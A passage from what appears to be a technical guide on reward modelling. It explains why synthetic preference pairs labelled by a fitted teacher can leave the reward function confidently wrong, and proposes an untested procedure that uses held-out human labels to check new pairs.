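The pairs that would add the most coverage are usually those that the teacher is least able to label. For a linear teacher fitted to the project's own human labels, the same number measures both. Let H be the sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over the human-labelled pairs, which is the total information they give about the weights. For a new pair with difference vector z, compute

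zᵀH⁻¹z

This is approximately the variance of the teacher's predicted margin for the pair. Multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives the proportion by which one human label on the pair would increase the determinant of H, a standard measure of total information.

Suppose people have labelled 100 pairs that differ by one unit of length and four that differ by one false statement. If both true weights have a size of 1, p(1 − p) is about 0.2.

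| The new pair differs in | Standard error of the teacher's margin | Information added by one human label |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2 | 1% |
| False statements | 1.1 | 25% |

The teacher will almost certainly label the length pair correctly, but people had already settled that question. The teacher's weight on false statements has a nearly one-in-five chance of having the wrong sign, though this estimate is rough because there are only four labels. If the sign is wrong, the teacher will label every false-statement pair the wrong way round. Generating 10,000 of these pairs would then raise the smallest eigenvalue of M and make the reward function wrong with high confidence.

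A project can avoid this trade-off by getting labels from an outside teacher, such as a general language model, or by having a model insert an error into one response, which fixes the label in advance. These labels may be reliable, but the project can't check them without human labels on such pairs. It could ask people to label the pairs with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, which is close to what active choice of pairs does, but a project that needs synthetic data has too few labels to do this everywhere.

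A gap needs filling only if the policy's responses differ in that direction or optimisation could make them do so.

### A procedure for checking new pairs

A project can limit the risk by using some of its human labels in the regions where it adds synthetic pairs. The following procedure is an untested proposal.

1. Measure the gaps. Sample pairs of responses from the policy, including the high-scoring ones that best-of-N choice would pick, and compute their difference vectors. Look for directions in which these pairs differ a lot and the human-labelled pairs hardly at all. Readable features such as length, false statements or tone are easiest to work with.
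2. Generate pairs that differ in those directions and are otherwise similar. Compute the difference vectors of the finished pairs as well, because a model that is told to change the tone may change the length too.
3. Before applying any confidence filter, draw about 50 pairs at random from each direction and have people label them without seeing the teacher's labels. If people would split 80 to 20 on such pairs, a perfect teacher will agree with about 40 of the 50 labels and one with the wrong sign with about 10. Fifty labels are enough to tell these apart, though they measure the agreement rate only to within about 11 points.
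4. Collect another 50 human labels per direction and keep them for testing. Fit one reward function to all the other human labels, including those from step 3, and a second one to the same labels plus the synthetic pairs. Without the labels from step 3, the first function would be at an unfair disadvantage.
5. Compare the two functions on the test pairs, and also on ordinary held-out pairs to make sure that nothing else got worse. With four directions there are 200 test pairs. If the functions disagree on 40 of them and the second is right on 28, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

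The test labels must come from the new region, because held-out pairs from the original data have the same gaps as the training pairs. If people want different things, the labels in steps 3 and 4 should come from a range of identified people, or the check will only confirm the majority's preference.

Four directions require 400 human labels, a large share of a 1,000-label budget. A project with that budget could start with the one or two directions in which the policy's responses vary most. If the synthetic pairs fail the test, the project can discard them and still train on the new human labels, which cover differences that hardly anyone had compared.
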